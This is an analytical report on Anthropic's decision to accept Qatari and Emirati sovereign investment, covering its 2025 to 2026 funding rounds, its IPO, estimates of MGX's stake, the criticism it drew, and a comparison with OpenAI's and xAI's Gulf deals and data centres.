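The promise not to build data centres also doesn't stop other companies from running Claude in the Gulf. Microsoft uses chips in the UAE to serve Anthropic's models. If Claude itself runs on those chips, its weights are in the country even though Anthropic has built nothing there. The risk is of the same kind as training a new frontier model in Abu Dhabi, but smaller because Microsoft controls the facility.

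Preventing repression inside the Gulf states was also a goal in Amodei's 2024 essay, but keeping data centres out of Abu Dhabi does little to protect an Emirati dissident, because the security services could use an AI model on servers anywhere. That protection depends entirely on the acceptable use policy, so "pure positive" is a strong phrase for sales to a government with the UAE's record. Anthropic can close the account of a customer it catches using Claude for surveillance, but it is much harder to tell whether an ordinary request to sort or summarise messages comes from a marketing department or an intelligence service.

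**Purely financial terms.** Anthropic had already taken money from an investor it did not trust with control. Amodei told Kantrowitz that he gave Sam Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board because he had heard Bankman-Fried was difficult to work with. When FTX collapsed in 2022, its administrators took over a valuable stake that gave them no say in how Anthropic was run. Amodei's account supports CNBC's report that the shares ATIC later bought from FTX had no voting rights.

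Bankman-Fried's investment was a weak test of soft power, though. FTX collapsed about a year after he invested, and Anthropic never had to refuse him something while hoping for more money. A contract can deny a Gulf fund votes and technical access, but Anthropic may still want the fund to join the next round. Refusing a request is easy when the fund supplies a small part of the money and other investors are waiting. It is harder if the lab has signed contracts for chips that it can pay for only if the fund returns. "Hold firm if they ask" is a statement of intent, and Amodei had just explained why it might be difficult to carry out.

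Anthropic could have made the intention more binding by publishing it. Instead, it told only its staff, who might have been the only people to notice if the company loosened the terms. The leak partly corrected this, because journalists can now compare each new deal with what Amodei promised.

So far Gulf investment has not stopped Anthropic from lobbying for export controls. Amodei discussed them with Trump administration officials and senators in December 2025, three months after the Qatari investment, according to Jones's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (2025). By November 2026 MGX had also become a shareholder, and Amodei was urging Congress to pass legislation strengthening the controls, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

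This is only modest evidence of independence, because Anthropic's case for controls is mainly about China. Criticism of chip sales to Abu Dhabi would be stronger evidence. The Intercept notes that a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026 focused its warnings about authoritarian AI on China and did not mention that an Emirati state fund owned part of the company. The omission may have been a courtesy to an investor, but China is by far the stronger competitor in AI, and a paper on the subject would have focused on it anyway.

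Amodei called the decision "the right one overall", but the public passages of the memo do not explain how he weighed the benefits against the harms. Judged only by its consequences, enriching the Emirati leadership is a fairly small harm because it is already so rich. He seems to have underrated the harm to Anthropic's reputation by treating it as a communication problem. Anthropic plans to make AI safer by persuading governments and setting an example for rivals, and both require people to believe that it means what it says.

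Matthew Tokson, the law professor who called the company's stance cynical, is an example of how that belief can erode. He told The Intercept that AI companies use patriotic language to win lighter regulation. That motive doesn't fit Anthropic well. Albergotti reported that in the spring of 2025 the company was lobbying members of Congress against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Tokson may be wrong about Anthropic, but the mistake is easy to make because the company warns against authoritarian AI while an authoritarian government is one of its owners.

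### Did the need for money override principle?

Most of the press treated the memo as a reversal. Tangermann wrote that Amodei "simply can't let his conscience win", and took the episode as a sign that even the more ethical AI companies were giving up their goals to pay for infrastructure. Kurko called the decision an ethical reversal but thought the dilemma might be unavoidable for AI companies.

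Both compared the memo with Anthropic's reported exclusion of Saudi investors in 2024. The plan Amodei described named the UAE and Qatar but not Saudi Arabia, so the comparison is less damaging than it looks. Anthropic had also accepted Abu Dhabi as an owner in 2024, when it consented to ATIC's purchase of shares from FTX. Kurko mentions the sale but wrongly describes it as a buyout of Anthropic's stake in FTX. Bloomberg Government wrote that Anthropic had previously "ignored" Middle Eastern sovereign wealth, which is fair if it means money paid to Anthropic itself.

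In 2024 Anthropic had allowed a Gulf buyer to acquire another shareholder's stake, and received none of the money. In 2025 it sought Gulf investment for itself. It gave up its reluctance to depend on autocratic governments for capital and joined, in a limited way, a race that Amodei thought nobody should be running. Anthropic had never published that reluctance as a rule. Nor had it published the rule Amodei argued against, "No bad person should ever benefit from our success," which was an easy target because hardly any company could satisfy it. A much narrower rule, such as refusing money from governments that imprison their critics, would have excluded the UAE and still left Anthropic with most of the world's investors.

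Anthropic kept its position on compute. It continued to ask for strict export controls, and Amodei ruled out data centres in the Gulf while OpenAI was planning one there. He said this put the company at a disadvantage. It is unclear how large the disadvantage was, because he told Kantrowitz in the same month that the data centres Anthropic was building with partners such as Amazon were not substantially smaller than anyone else's. If Anthropic could get enough compute at home, it gave up less by refusing to build in the Gulf.

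The claim that funding needs overrode principles is therefore about half right. Anthropic set aside an unwritten reluctance about investors because it needed money, and Amodei told his staff so openly. It kept its written policy on chips and data centres, which was more important to his view of the danger.

In the interview, Amodei said that Anthropic had refused to match the enormous pay packages Meta was then offering AI researchers, because doing so would violate its principle of paying people at the same level equally. He thought such offers could hurt the company only if it panicked and treated its people unfairly. He was less willing to trust in the mission when the competition was over capital. One difference is that equal pay probably helped Anthropic keep its staff, while turning down Gulf investors would have brought no comparable benefit.

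### Can one company's restraint matter?

The best defence of the decision is that refusing Gulf money would only have weakened Anthropic. MGX had invested in OpenAI nine months earlier and was helping to fund its data centres in the United States, so Gulf states were going to own stakes in frontier AI whatever Anthropic did. If Anthropic had refused their money, labs less worried about authoritarian power would have gained ground on it. Amodei made the same point about safety in the interview when he said that one company's willingness to slow down doesn't stop the others.

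The problem with this argument is that every lab can make it. Suppose all the labs would prefer that none of them took money from autocratic governments, but each takes it because it expects the others to. They then end up in a situation none of them wanted, and each can truthfully say that it could not have prevented this alone. According to Clark, OpenAI's 2017 "countries plan" was meant to put governments in this kind of prisoner's dilemma so that they would pay. As Amodei described it, the labs were now in one themselves, and the Gulf funds could choose among them.

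The defence also assumes that Anthropic's choice does not affect what other labs do. This conflicts with the idea of a race to the top, in which a practice at Anthropic makes it easier for people at other labs to argue for the same practice. If a responsible scaling policy can spread this way, so can a willingness to take Gulf money. Once Anthropic has an Emirati investor, employees at other labs will find it harder to argue against having one.

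An OpenAI spokesperson told Kantrowitz, for a profile published that same month, that the way OpenAI chose partners, released models and raised money was now normal across the industry, and that Anthropic did the same. The statement didn't mention the Gulf, and Anthropic's decision did not cause OpenAI's, since OpenAI had taken MGX's money long before. But Anthropic's decision did remove an example of a leading lab that raised billions without asking Gulf governments for money, which supporters of a common rule might have found useful.

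The two positions can be consistent, because a company can support a law that would bind everyone and still behave as its competitors do until the law exists, much as a person can vote for higher taxes without voluntarily paying more. Anthropic went further than this on chips, campaigning for limits and also keeping its own data centres out of the region. But none of the three changes it recommended in April 2025 would have restricted the shares that foreign governments can hold in American AI labs, or required labs to disclose the terms on which they sell them. Amodei's complaint that collective action had failed is therefore convincing about data centres but not about the kind of deal he was proposing. Anthropic could have asked Congress for an ownership limit that also applied to OpenAI, its main rival, and so would not have put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

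## Anthropic's funding from Qatar and Abu Dhabi, 2025 to 2026

Six weeks after Amodei's message to staff, Anthropic announced the first Gulf investment that went to the company itself, from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, QIA. QIA also took part in both of Anthropic's large private funding rounds in 2026. Abu Dhabi's MGX joined those two rounds and bought more shares when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

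### The private rounds

| Date | Raised | Post-money valuation | QIA | MGX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Named as a significant investor | Not named |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | Took part | Co-lead |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Took part | Took part |

In July 2025 Anthropic was in talks to raise up to $5 billion, but it raised $13 billion in a round led by the investment firm ICONIQ, with Fidelity and Lightspeed as co-leads. Anthropic listed QIA as one of 19 other significant investors and gave no amount for any of them. An equal split among all 22 would be about $590 million each. QIA probably invested less than that, because lead investors usually put in more than the rest, but this is only a rough guide.

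MGX's contribution to the February round is a little clearer. On 10 February Bloomberg reported that the fund was in talks to provide "hundreds of millions of dollars" to a round of more than $20 billion, and that the size was not final. Two days later Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, and the American firm Coatue led the round, and MGX was one of five co-leads, according to Combs, in *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding*. An investment of $500 million would be 1.7 per cent of the total. MGX's role as a co-lead suggests that it invested a substantial sum, but there is no fixed minimum for co-leads.

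Darasha lists four leads and six co-leads for the May round, none of them a Gulf fund. MGX and QIA both took part, again without disclosing how much they invested. GIC was a co-lead this time, so Singapore had a more prominent role than either Gulf state in the two 2026 rounds.

Anthropic sold a stake of only 7 or 8 per cent in each round, so a fund could have been important to the fundraising and still received very little of the company. One that supplied a tenth of the money would have received less than 1 per cent.

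### The stock market listing

Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026. It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including the extra shares its banks had an option to buy (Anthropic, 2026). The offering and a separate private placement together raised about $119.5 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). The placement raised $26 billion of this from seven buyers, all technology companies (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement*, 2026). MGX added to its stake through the public offering, but the size of its purchase is unknown.

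The cover of Anthropic's *S-1/A-3* (2026), an amended prospectus dated two days before the listing, describes the company's classes of shares, none of which is reserved for state investors. Class A shares, the kind sold to the public, carry one vote each. Class N shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", carry no votes. A company set up by Anthropic's founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors.

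American rules require a prospectus to list anyone who owns more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares. MGX probably owns about 2 per cent of Anthropic, so the company did not have to name it or disclose the size of its stake.

Anthropic warned investors that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). That risk does not depend on who owns the company's shares. But a government hostile to Anthropic could use the Emirati stake as a reason to investigate it, much as American regulators' concerns about G42 delayed the listing of the chipmaker Cerebras.

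### Where MGX's $20 billion gain came from

MGX's reported paper gain of about $20 billion is far too large to have come from an investment of a few hundred million dollars in February. AP's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion at the issue price. At the first day's close of $97.17, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, or 4.6 times its February valuation. The price of each share rose by less than that because Anthropic had issued new shares in the meantime. A $500 million investment in February would therefore have grown to at most $2.3 billion, for a gain of at most $1.8 billion, less than a tenth of what MGX reported.

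The same calculation for other dates gives the amount MGX would have had to invest to make $20 billion from a single purchase.

| Date of purchase | Valuation or share price | Growth by the close on 19 November 2026 | Investment needed for a $20 billion gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024, from FTX | $30.0045 a share, before the apparent split | 32 times | $0.6 billion |
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | About 15 times | $1.4 billion |
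| September 2025 | $183 billion | At most 9.6 times | At least $2.3 billion |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | At most 4.6 times | At least $5.5 billion |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | At most 1.8 times | At least $25 billion |
| November 2026, in the offering | $83 a share | 1.17 times | $117 billion |

The March 2025 figure comes from *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch. The FTX buyers got no discount, because investors paid the same price, shown in the first row, for most of the new shares Anthropic sold in early 2024, according to Notice's *Anthropic Report* (2024).

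For most of these dates, a single purchase can't explain the gain. MGX would have had to spend more in the public offering than the offering raised. In May it would have had to supply nearly 40 per cent of a round that it neither led nor co-led. A February purchase of $5.5 billion would have been more than five times the top of Bloomberg's range. MGX could hardly have invested $2.3 billion in September 2025 without being listed among the significant investors. In March 2025 it would have had to supply 40 per cent of a $3.5 billion round, four months before Amodei told staff that Anthropic would look for Gulf money.

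That leaves shares someone bought earlier at a lower price, most obviously those that ATIC, the company tied to Mubadala, bought from FTX. They would have gained $15.7 billion by the first day's close. According to Varghese, an MGX spokesperson attributed the fund's attractive average entry price to investing across several rounds. This would fit a transfer of ATIC's shares to MGX, though neither fund has confirmed one. The explanation also requires MGX to have taken over the shares at or near their original cost, because if it had paid the market price in 2025, much of the profit would belong to Mubadala.

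Even with ATIC's shares, more than $4 billion of the gain is unexplained. To make that much on the February round alone, MGX would have had to invest at least $1.2 billion. If it invested $500 million in February and made the rest of its gain on the May round, it would have had to invest about $3 billion more in May. So the 2024 shares probably account for most of the profit, but MGX must also have invested over a billion dollars in 2026, unless it bought other cheap shares, perhaps from employees or early investors.

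The gain also implies a minimum stake, since a holding worth at least $20 billion at $97.17 a share is at least 206 million shares. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) cites the filing's expected total of 13.09 billion shares after the offering. MGX therefore had at least 1.5 per cent of the company, or a little under 2 per cent if its shares cost $5 billion.

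*Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) reports that the two venture capital firms, among Anthropic's best-known backers, held stakes worth about $25 billion each at the end of the first week after the IPO. MGX was close behind them. *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 界面, reports that MGX's $20 billion paper gain would make it one of the largest institutional shareholders, excluding founders and strategic investors. The Intercept's description of the stake in June as relatively small is fair in comparison with the whole company, but not with other financial investors' holdings.

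MGX's first fund for outside investors had already backed 14 companies. If Anthropic is one of them, some of the profit may belong to people outside Abu Dhabi.

### How much Anthropic needed the money

The February figures give little support to Amodei's claim that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without Gulf capital. Without a $500 million investment from MGX, Anthropic would have raised $29.5 billion instead of $30 billion. The round had also grown by up to $10 billion in the two days since Bloomberg's report, so other investors were evidently willing to put in more.

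The result is similar even if the Gulf funds invested much more than this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the first public version of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. If MGX and QIA together supplied a tenth of all three private rounds, or $10.8 billion, Anthropic would have had about $120 billion without their money.

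By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic had used only $10 billion of its investors' money by mid-2026. The total may have been nearer $14 billion at the end of 2025, because Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It had already raised nearly $20 billion by July 2025, before any Gulf fund had paid it anything. In hindsight, that would have covered the cash it used through mid-2026.

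Amodei could not have known that. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $5 billion in August 2025, up from about $1 billion at the start of the year, and few companies could safely plan on such growth continuing. A large cash balance is also useful before it is spent, because suppliers would have been less willing to reserve so much computing capacity for a company with no cash. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to $895.4 billion of future computing, of which its cash covered only about 15 per cent. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term computing contracts and went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. It could easily afford the loss, but such changes are a good reason to hold more cash than it currently needs.

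Percentages also don't show how one investor affects the others. A round can fail if an important investor pulls out and scares off the rest. This was unlikely in February, when the round ended up well above its expected size, but it is harder to rule out for September 2025, when Anthropic was seeking so much money from investors for the first time.

Gulf demand may also have raised Anthropic's share price. If MGX's interest raised the February valuation by just 1 per cent, existing shareholders gained about $300 million, because Anthropic sold a slightly smaller stake for the same $30 billion. That gain is more than half the size of a $500 million investment. Outsiders cannot tell whether MGX had this effect.

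The prospect of later investment may have mattered more than either. Both funds invested again in 2026, and a company planning several years of heavy spending benefits from investors who can do that. Anthropic also had larger American backers able to invest again. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. Either company could have replaced everything the Gulf funds are likely to have contributed. But both also supply Anthropic's chips and data centres, and Anthropic has promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud in ten years. Money from MGX or QIA would have made Anthropic slightly less dependent on them.

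Anthropic did not need MGX's money by the time of the listing. Investors had ordered close to seven times as many shares as were on offer, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News. Companies usually have some say in how their banks distribute shares in an offering, so Anthropic could probably have left MGX out and still raised the same amount. Excluding MGX would have achieved little, since it was already a large shareholder and could have bought shares on the market the next day. Still, Amodei had justified Gulf money as a necessity he was not happy about, and Anthropic continued to accept it when it no longer needed to.

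### Whether Anthropic kept its limits

In his message, Amodei said the investment would be purely financial and Anthropic would build no data centres in the Gulf. Public evidence suggests that Anthropic has kept to both limits, although a private agreement could have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic has found its computing power elsewhere. Its announcement of the May round lists agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts, with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for another five, and with SpaceX for access to the Colossus 1 and 2 data centres in the United States. The Amazon and Google agreements together cover ten times the planned capacity of Stargate UAE. Anthropic is also not on the Commerce Department's July 2026 list of approved chip recipients, which a company planning to build in the UAE would have wanted to join. Claude may still run there on Microsoft's computers, but Anthropic's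 promise covered only its own data centres.

Abu Dhabi profits from its Anthropic shares and, in a small way, from the American data centres that Anthropic uses under the SpaceX agreement. MGX has invested in SpaceX, and Anthropic is one of the companies that pay SpaceX for computing capacity. According to Varghese, MGX's directors noted in October that SpaceX's revenue from leasing computing capacity was growing faster. By Amodei's reasoning, this profit is harmless because the chips are in the United States and a minority shareholder in SpaceX does not control them.

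No Gulf fund is known to have a seat on Anthropic's board. The venture capital firm Spark Capital gained board representation after leading a $450 million round in 2023, but by 2026 an investment of several hundred million dollars bought about 0.1% of the company.

MGX now has some votes because the shares it bought in the offering were Class A. If all its shares are Class A, it has roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. Its stake is therefore no longer strictly "purely financial", although its votes give it almost no power while the founders have a majority.

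No one has reported that Anthropic gave either fund commercial favours in exchange for its money. Domain records suggest that staff at MGX and G42 can use Claude, which is the closest thing to evidence of such favours, but an ordinary subscription would hardly be a concession. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with Abu Dhabi went much further.

Anthropic also seems to have taken no Saudi money in its private rounds. Fortune (2026) lists sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi among its backers, but none from Saudi Arabia. Semafor's statement that Anthropic "initially ruled out taking the region's money" is too broad, because Anthropic consented to ATIC's purchase. Now that Anthropic is public, it cannot choose all its shareholders, and Saudi Arabia's PIF could buy Class A shares through a broker. If Anthropic still wants to limit foreign governments' influence, it will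 have to use its voting rules and control what it sells and to whom.

### The charge of a double standard

In May 2026, the month of its largest private funding round, Anthropic published a policy paper on the United States' lead in AI. "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment," the company wrote. It described how the Chinese Communist Party already used AI to censor speech, repress dissidents, hack foreign governments and companies, and strengthen its army. It also described the use of facial recognition and other biometric technology against ethnic minorities.

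The Intercept responded on 6 June, nine days after Anthropic announced the round. Its reporter Sam Biddle pointed out that the paper did not mention that Abu Dhabi owned part of the company, and argued that this double standard made Anthropic "as calculating and ethically flexible as any of its competitors". He also thought that AI companies used the race with China to fight regulation, and noted that the United States used AI for surveillance and war too.

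Anthropic declined to comment, so its answer has to be inferred from the distinction Amodei drew in 2025 between sharing in the profits and controlling the technology. On this view, the investment is consistent with the paper, which was about leading the development and use of AI, because MGX leads neither at Anthropic.

This is a good answer to the charge that the investment puts AI in authoritarian hands, but it does not explain why Anthropic treats one authoritarian state as an adversary and another as an acceptable shareholder. If a small financial stake is harmless whoever owns it, a Chinese state fund could have one too. Anthropic would presumably refuse, and it could sensibly reply that China is a military rival of the United States with leading AI labs of its own, whereas the UAE is an American partner that depends on American chips. But these reasons are about alliances and power,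 while the paper presented the contest as one between democracies and authoritarian regimes, and an Emirati dissident could recognise several of the abuses it lists.

The criticism is therefore stronger against what Anthropic wrote than against what it did. Anthropic named QIA and MGX when it announced the rounds, so it was not hiding the investments, but it left them out of a paper on authoritarian power, where they were most relevant. The company could have answered much of the criticism with a paragraph that named its Gulf investors, set out their rights and explained why it considered the risk acceptable.

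Anthropic and OpenAI look alike on ownership, which is the subject of Biddle's article. The comparison with competitors still goes too far, at least on the Gulf, because Anthropic has refused to build data centres there and OpenAI has not.

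## xAI as a comparison

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, has taken money from investors in four Gulf states and agreed to put computing power in Saudi Arabia. Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with a lab that never shared their worries about authoritarian AI would help show whether their warnings changed anything, but it is unclear whether xAI is such a lab.

### What xAI says it is for

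xAI describes its mission as "advancing humanity's collective understanding of the universe through AI" in a press release from its Saudi partner, HUMAIN (2025). SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns xAI, told investors in May 2026 that this mission required a "truth-seeking" approach, and called his social network X a "free speech platform". This purpose concerns what AI can discover and say, not which governments should control it.

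Musk, however, co-founded OpenAI and had a history of concern about AI. xAI's mission statement can't show that he is indifferent to authoritarian power, because a mission statement is a poor guide to everything a founder believes. Comparing how the companies presented their deals is safer. Altman and Amodei had to reconcile taking Gulf money with their published warnings, whereas xAI announced its Saudi partnership without raising the issue.

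### Gulf investors, round by round

xAI's first Gulf backers were private. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal and Kingdom Holding, the Saudi investment firm he controls, joined a $6 billion round in May 2024, which Fortune (2024) reported at a valuation of $18 billion before the new money. The state funds came in that December. MGX, QIA and the Oman Investment Authority all took part in a second $6 billion round, according to Nagraj (2024), in *Saudi Arabia's Kingdom Holding and Qatar's QIA among investors in $6bn funding*. Oman's fund said it wanted to diversify its international portfolio, as Sharikat Mubasher reported. Kingdom Holding invested about $400 million this time, and its filing put xAI's value at $45 billion, according to China Daily (2024).

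The details of xAI's next round are less certain. An unnamed source told Bloomberg in September 2025 that xAI had raised over $10 billion at a $200 billion valuation (Bloomberg, *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation*, 2025). Some or all of that money may be part of the $20 billion round that xAI announced on 6 January 2026. Six weeks later, Humain announced that it had invested $3 billion in that round (Bowden, *xAI Receives $3B Investment From Saudi Arabia’s HUMAIN*, 2026).

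| Date | Raised | Gulf investors and known amounts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $6 billion | Prince Alwaleed and Kingdom Holding |
| December 2024 | $6 billion | Kingdom Holding (about $400 million), MGX, QIA, Oman Investment Authority |
| September 2025 | Reportedly over $10 billion | QIA, Kingdom Holding |
| January 2026 | $20 billion | Humain ($3 billion), QIA, MGX |

The known amounts add up to $3.4 billion, a little over a tenth of the $32 billion that xAI raised in the other three rounds. The Gulf share must be higher, because this sum excludes everything from QIA, MGX and Oman. xAI also did not separate equity from debt in the January total of $20 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026). If part of that total was borrowed, Gulf investors supplied a larger share of the equity.

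Humain alone provided 15 per cent of the January round, while MGX probably provided less than 2 per cent of Anthropic's February round. xAI also needed the money more. The part of SpaceX that contains X and xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, so Humain's $3 billion would have covered less than six months of losses at that rate. The unit lost another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when its revenue was only $818 million, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026).

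### From xAI shares to SpaceX shares

SpaceX acquired xAI early in 2026, and Humain's xAI shares became SpaceX shares. Humain said its investment made it a "significant minority shareholder." xAI's Gulf investors had backed an AI lab, and after the merger they held small stakes in a company that also launches rockets, sells satellite internet and runs a secure satellite network for the American government.

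SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq on 12 June at $135 a share and closed its first day at $160.95, according to Arab News' *Kingdom Holding’s SpaceX stake jumps nearly 53% to $6.8bn after IPO* (2026). Saudi Arabia's PIF and the Kuwait Investment Authority had each ordered between $1 billion and $5 billion of shares, and people familiar with the matter expected QIA to make a significant commitment too (Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Draws Billions in Orders From Middle East Funds* (2026)). The offering was for about $75 billion, excluding any additional shares, so the Saudi and Kuwaiti orders together came to between 3 and 13 per cent of it.

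PIF held 154 million SpaceX shares worth $26.4 billion at the end of June, according to CairoScene's *Saudi PIF Discloses $26.38 Billion Stake in SpaceX* (2026). That was about 1.2 per cent of the company. Most of these shares probably came from earlier investments in SpaceX itself rather than from a bet on xAI. A $5 billion order would have bought at most 37 million shares in the offering. Humain's $3 billion could account for the other 117 million only if Humain had got them at about $26 each, less than a fifth of what investors paid a few months later.

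None of these holdings comes close to giving its owner control. Semafor's *Gulf’s SpaceX investors could be set for windfall following IPO* (2026) reported that the listing documents gave no details of Gulf shareholders because their stakes were too small. TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions* reported that Musk was set to keep a majority of the votes.

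### The Saudi data centre

Musk announced the data centre on 19 November 2025 at an investment forum in Washington, where Trump and Mohammed bin Salman also spoke (Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025)). Under a framework agreement, xAI and Humain would develop a network of data centres in the kingdom, including one of at least 500 megawatts. Its first phase would be 50 megawatts, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Announces xAI, Humain, Nvidia Partnership To Launch 500MW Project*.

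The main site would be half the size of Stargate UAE, but its stated purpose is more ambitious. Humain said that the Saudi site would be for "training, deploying, and scaling frontier AI models", while OpenAI's partners mostly describe their cluster as a place to run finished models.

Nvidia, which would sell the chips, helped bring the two sides together. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on an earnings call that the company's partnership with Musk had allowed it to "bring that opportunity to Saudi Arabia" (Fortune, 2025). Capital Brief's *Musk’s xAI to build 500MW data centre in Saudi data with Nvidia* cites a New York Times report that doubts about whether the kingdom could get American chips had held up the agreement. The Commerce Department removed part of that obstacle the same day by approving Humain's purchase of up to 35,000 advanced chips.

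The agreement also covers the use of Grok throughout Saudi Arabia. xAI's *Grok goes Global with KSA* (2025) promises a "unified national AI layer" for "every public and private entity". Taken literally, that includes the police and the intelligence services. Neither this announcement nor OpenAI's announcement of Stargate UAE contains any condition on surveillance or censorship. Any conditions known to apply to the chips came from the American government.

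xAI's own standard raises a different question. A truth-seeking model would have to give Saudi users an honest answer about who ordered the murder of Jamal Khashoggi, and Saudi ministries might not want to offer the public a service that did. xAI has not explained in the announcement what it would do if the government asked for a different answer. Someone who cared only about xAI's stated mission, and not at all about the balance of power between states, would still have a reason to ask for terms.

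### Where the project stands

A year later, there is no public report that construction has started at xAI's site or that either company has dropped it. Phenomenal World's June 2026 claim that xAI would "soon" be training models in Saudi Arabia now looks optimistic.

In October 2026, Humain announced up to 84 megawatts of new capacity, or about 27,000 chips, for delivery from the end of the year into 2027 (EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026)). At that ratio, the 35,000 chips approved in 2025 would use about 110 megawatts, a little over a fifth of xAI's planned site even if xAI got all of them. The capacity announced in October includes 50 megawatts for an American customer that Humain did not name (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). xAI's first phase is the same size, but many companies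 could want 50 megawatts, so the customer may not be xAI. The first customer at Humain's large campus in Neom is the cloud provider Nebius, not xAI (Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026)).

Money and electricity could both slow the project. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Humain was seeking outside investors as the Saudi government cut spending. The company said its plan for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 was on schedule despite the war with Iran. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that on 8 November Humain signed loans for chips that would use about 25 megawatts and for grid connections that could eventually serve 1 gigawatt.

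Saudi Arabia's data centres had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts at the last official count, less than xAI's site alone would need. Fortune dates that figure to early 2026, but *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026) dates it to early 2023. If the earlier date is right, the country may have considerably more capacity by now.

xAI may also want the site less than it did. Its computers drew about 0.8 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so another 500 megawatts would have been a major addition when Musk made the announcement. SpaceX has since planned more than $74 billion of AI campuses in Arizona and Texas, according to Sean (2026), in *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses*. The Arizona site alone would have 6 gigawatts, 12 times the Saudi figure, though both American projects still need local approval. If xAI never builds in Saudi Arabia, the practical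 difference between its position and Anthropic's will be smaller than their announcements suggest.

### Musk and OpenAI's deal in Abu Dhabi

Six months before his Saudi announcement, Musk tried to enter the Gulf through OpenAI's project. He warned G42 officials on a call that Trump would never approve their planned data centre unless xAI was part of it, according to *Elon Musk Tried to Block Sam Altman's Big AI Deal*, a Wall Street Journal report by Mattioli, Dawsey and Brown that relies on unnamed sources. Musk did not immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

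White House officials told the Journal that Musk got angry when he learned, shortly before Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025, that Altman would be going and that a deal was close. Musk then joined the trip. Trump and his officials reviewed the terms after Musk complained, and aides discussed how to calm him down. They went ahead with the deal without giving xAI a place in the first data centre. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE on 22 May, a week later than they had hoped. The review may have caused the delay, but the Journal does not say so.

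Musk had spent about $300 million to help re-elect Trump and had been a close adviser, so G42 had reason to take his warning seriously. His influence got the deal reviewed but did not change which companies were in it. However, xAI was on a shortlist of American companies that could buy most of the UAE's yearly allowance of chips. Mattioli and colleagues do not report whether its inclusion was related to his complaint.

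A senior White House official said that Musk had "relayed his concerns about fairness for all AI companies", which is an objection to Altman's advantage. Asking for a share of the project would have made little sense if Musk had thought it dangerous to put frontier computing power under an Emirati sheikh's control. However, the account comes from officials who wanted the deal to go through, and they may have left out other things he said.

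His intervention supports one part of Amodei's argument for taking Gulf money, that when one lab refuses an offer, another will accept it. xAI was ready to take OpenAI's place if OpenAI turned G42 down on principle. A refusal would still have had some effect, because G42 preferred OpenAI and would have had to settle for a partner with a much less popular product.

### What three companies can show

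OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all accepted money from MGX. OpenAI and Anthropic show that a lab can warn about authoritarian AI and still accept authoritarian governments as owners.

The labs' different decisions about data centres are much harder to explain. OpenAI had warned about authoritarian governments and xAI gave no such warning when it presented its deal, yet both agreed to build in the Gulf, and only Anthropic refused. Amodei's more specific belief, that computing power is what makes such governments dangerous, may explain the refusal. But Anthropic could also have refused because it could get huge amounts of capacity from Amazon and Google in the United States, or because it had worse relations with the White House, which controlled the chip licences.

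xAI took Saudi money and Anthropic reportedly refused it. This could reflect a difference in principles, in need, or both, since xAI's AI business had little revenue and heavy losses. Musk's control of his companies also matters, because he could approve a deal that a more independent board might have questioned. Outsiders know about disputes inside OpenAI and Anthropic because people kept notes or leaked messages. A similar dispute at xAI would not appear in press releases, so its absence there is not evidence that staff agreed.

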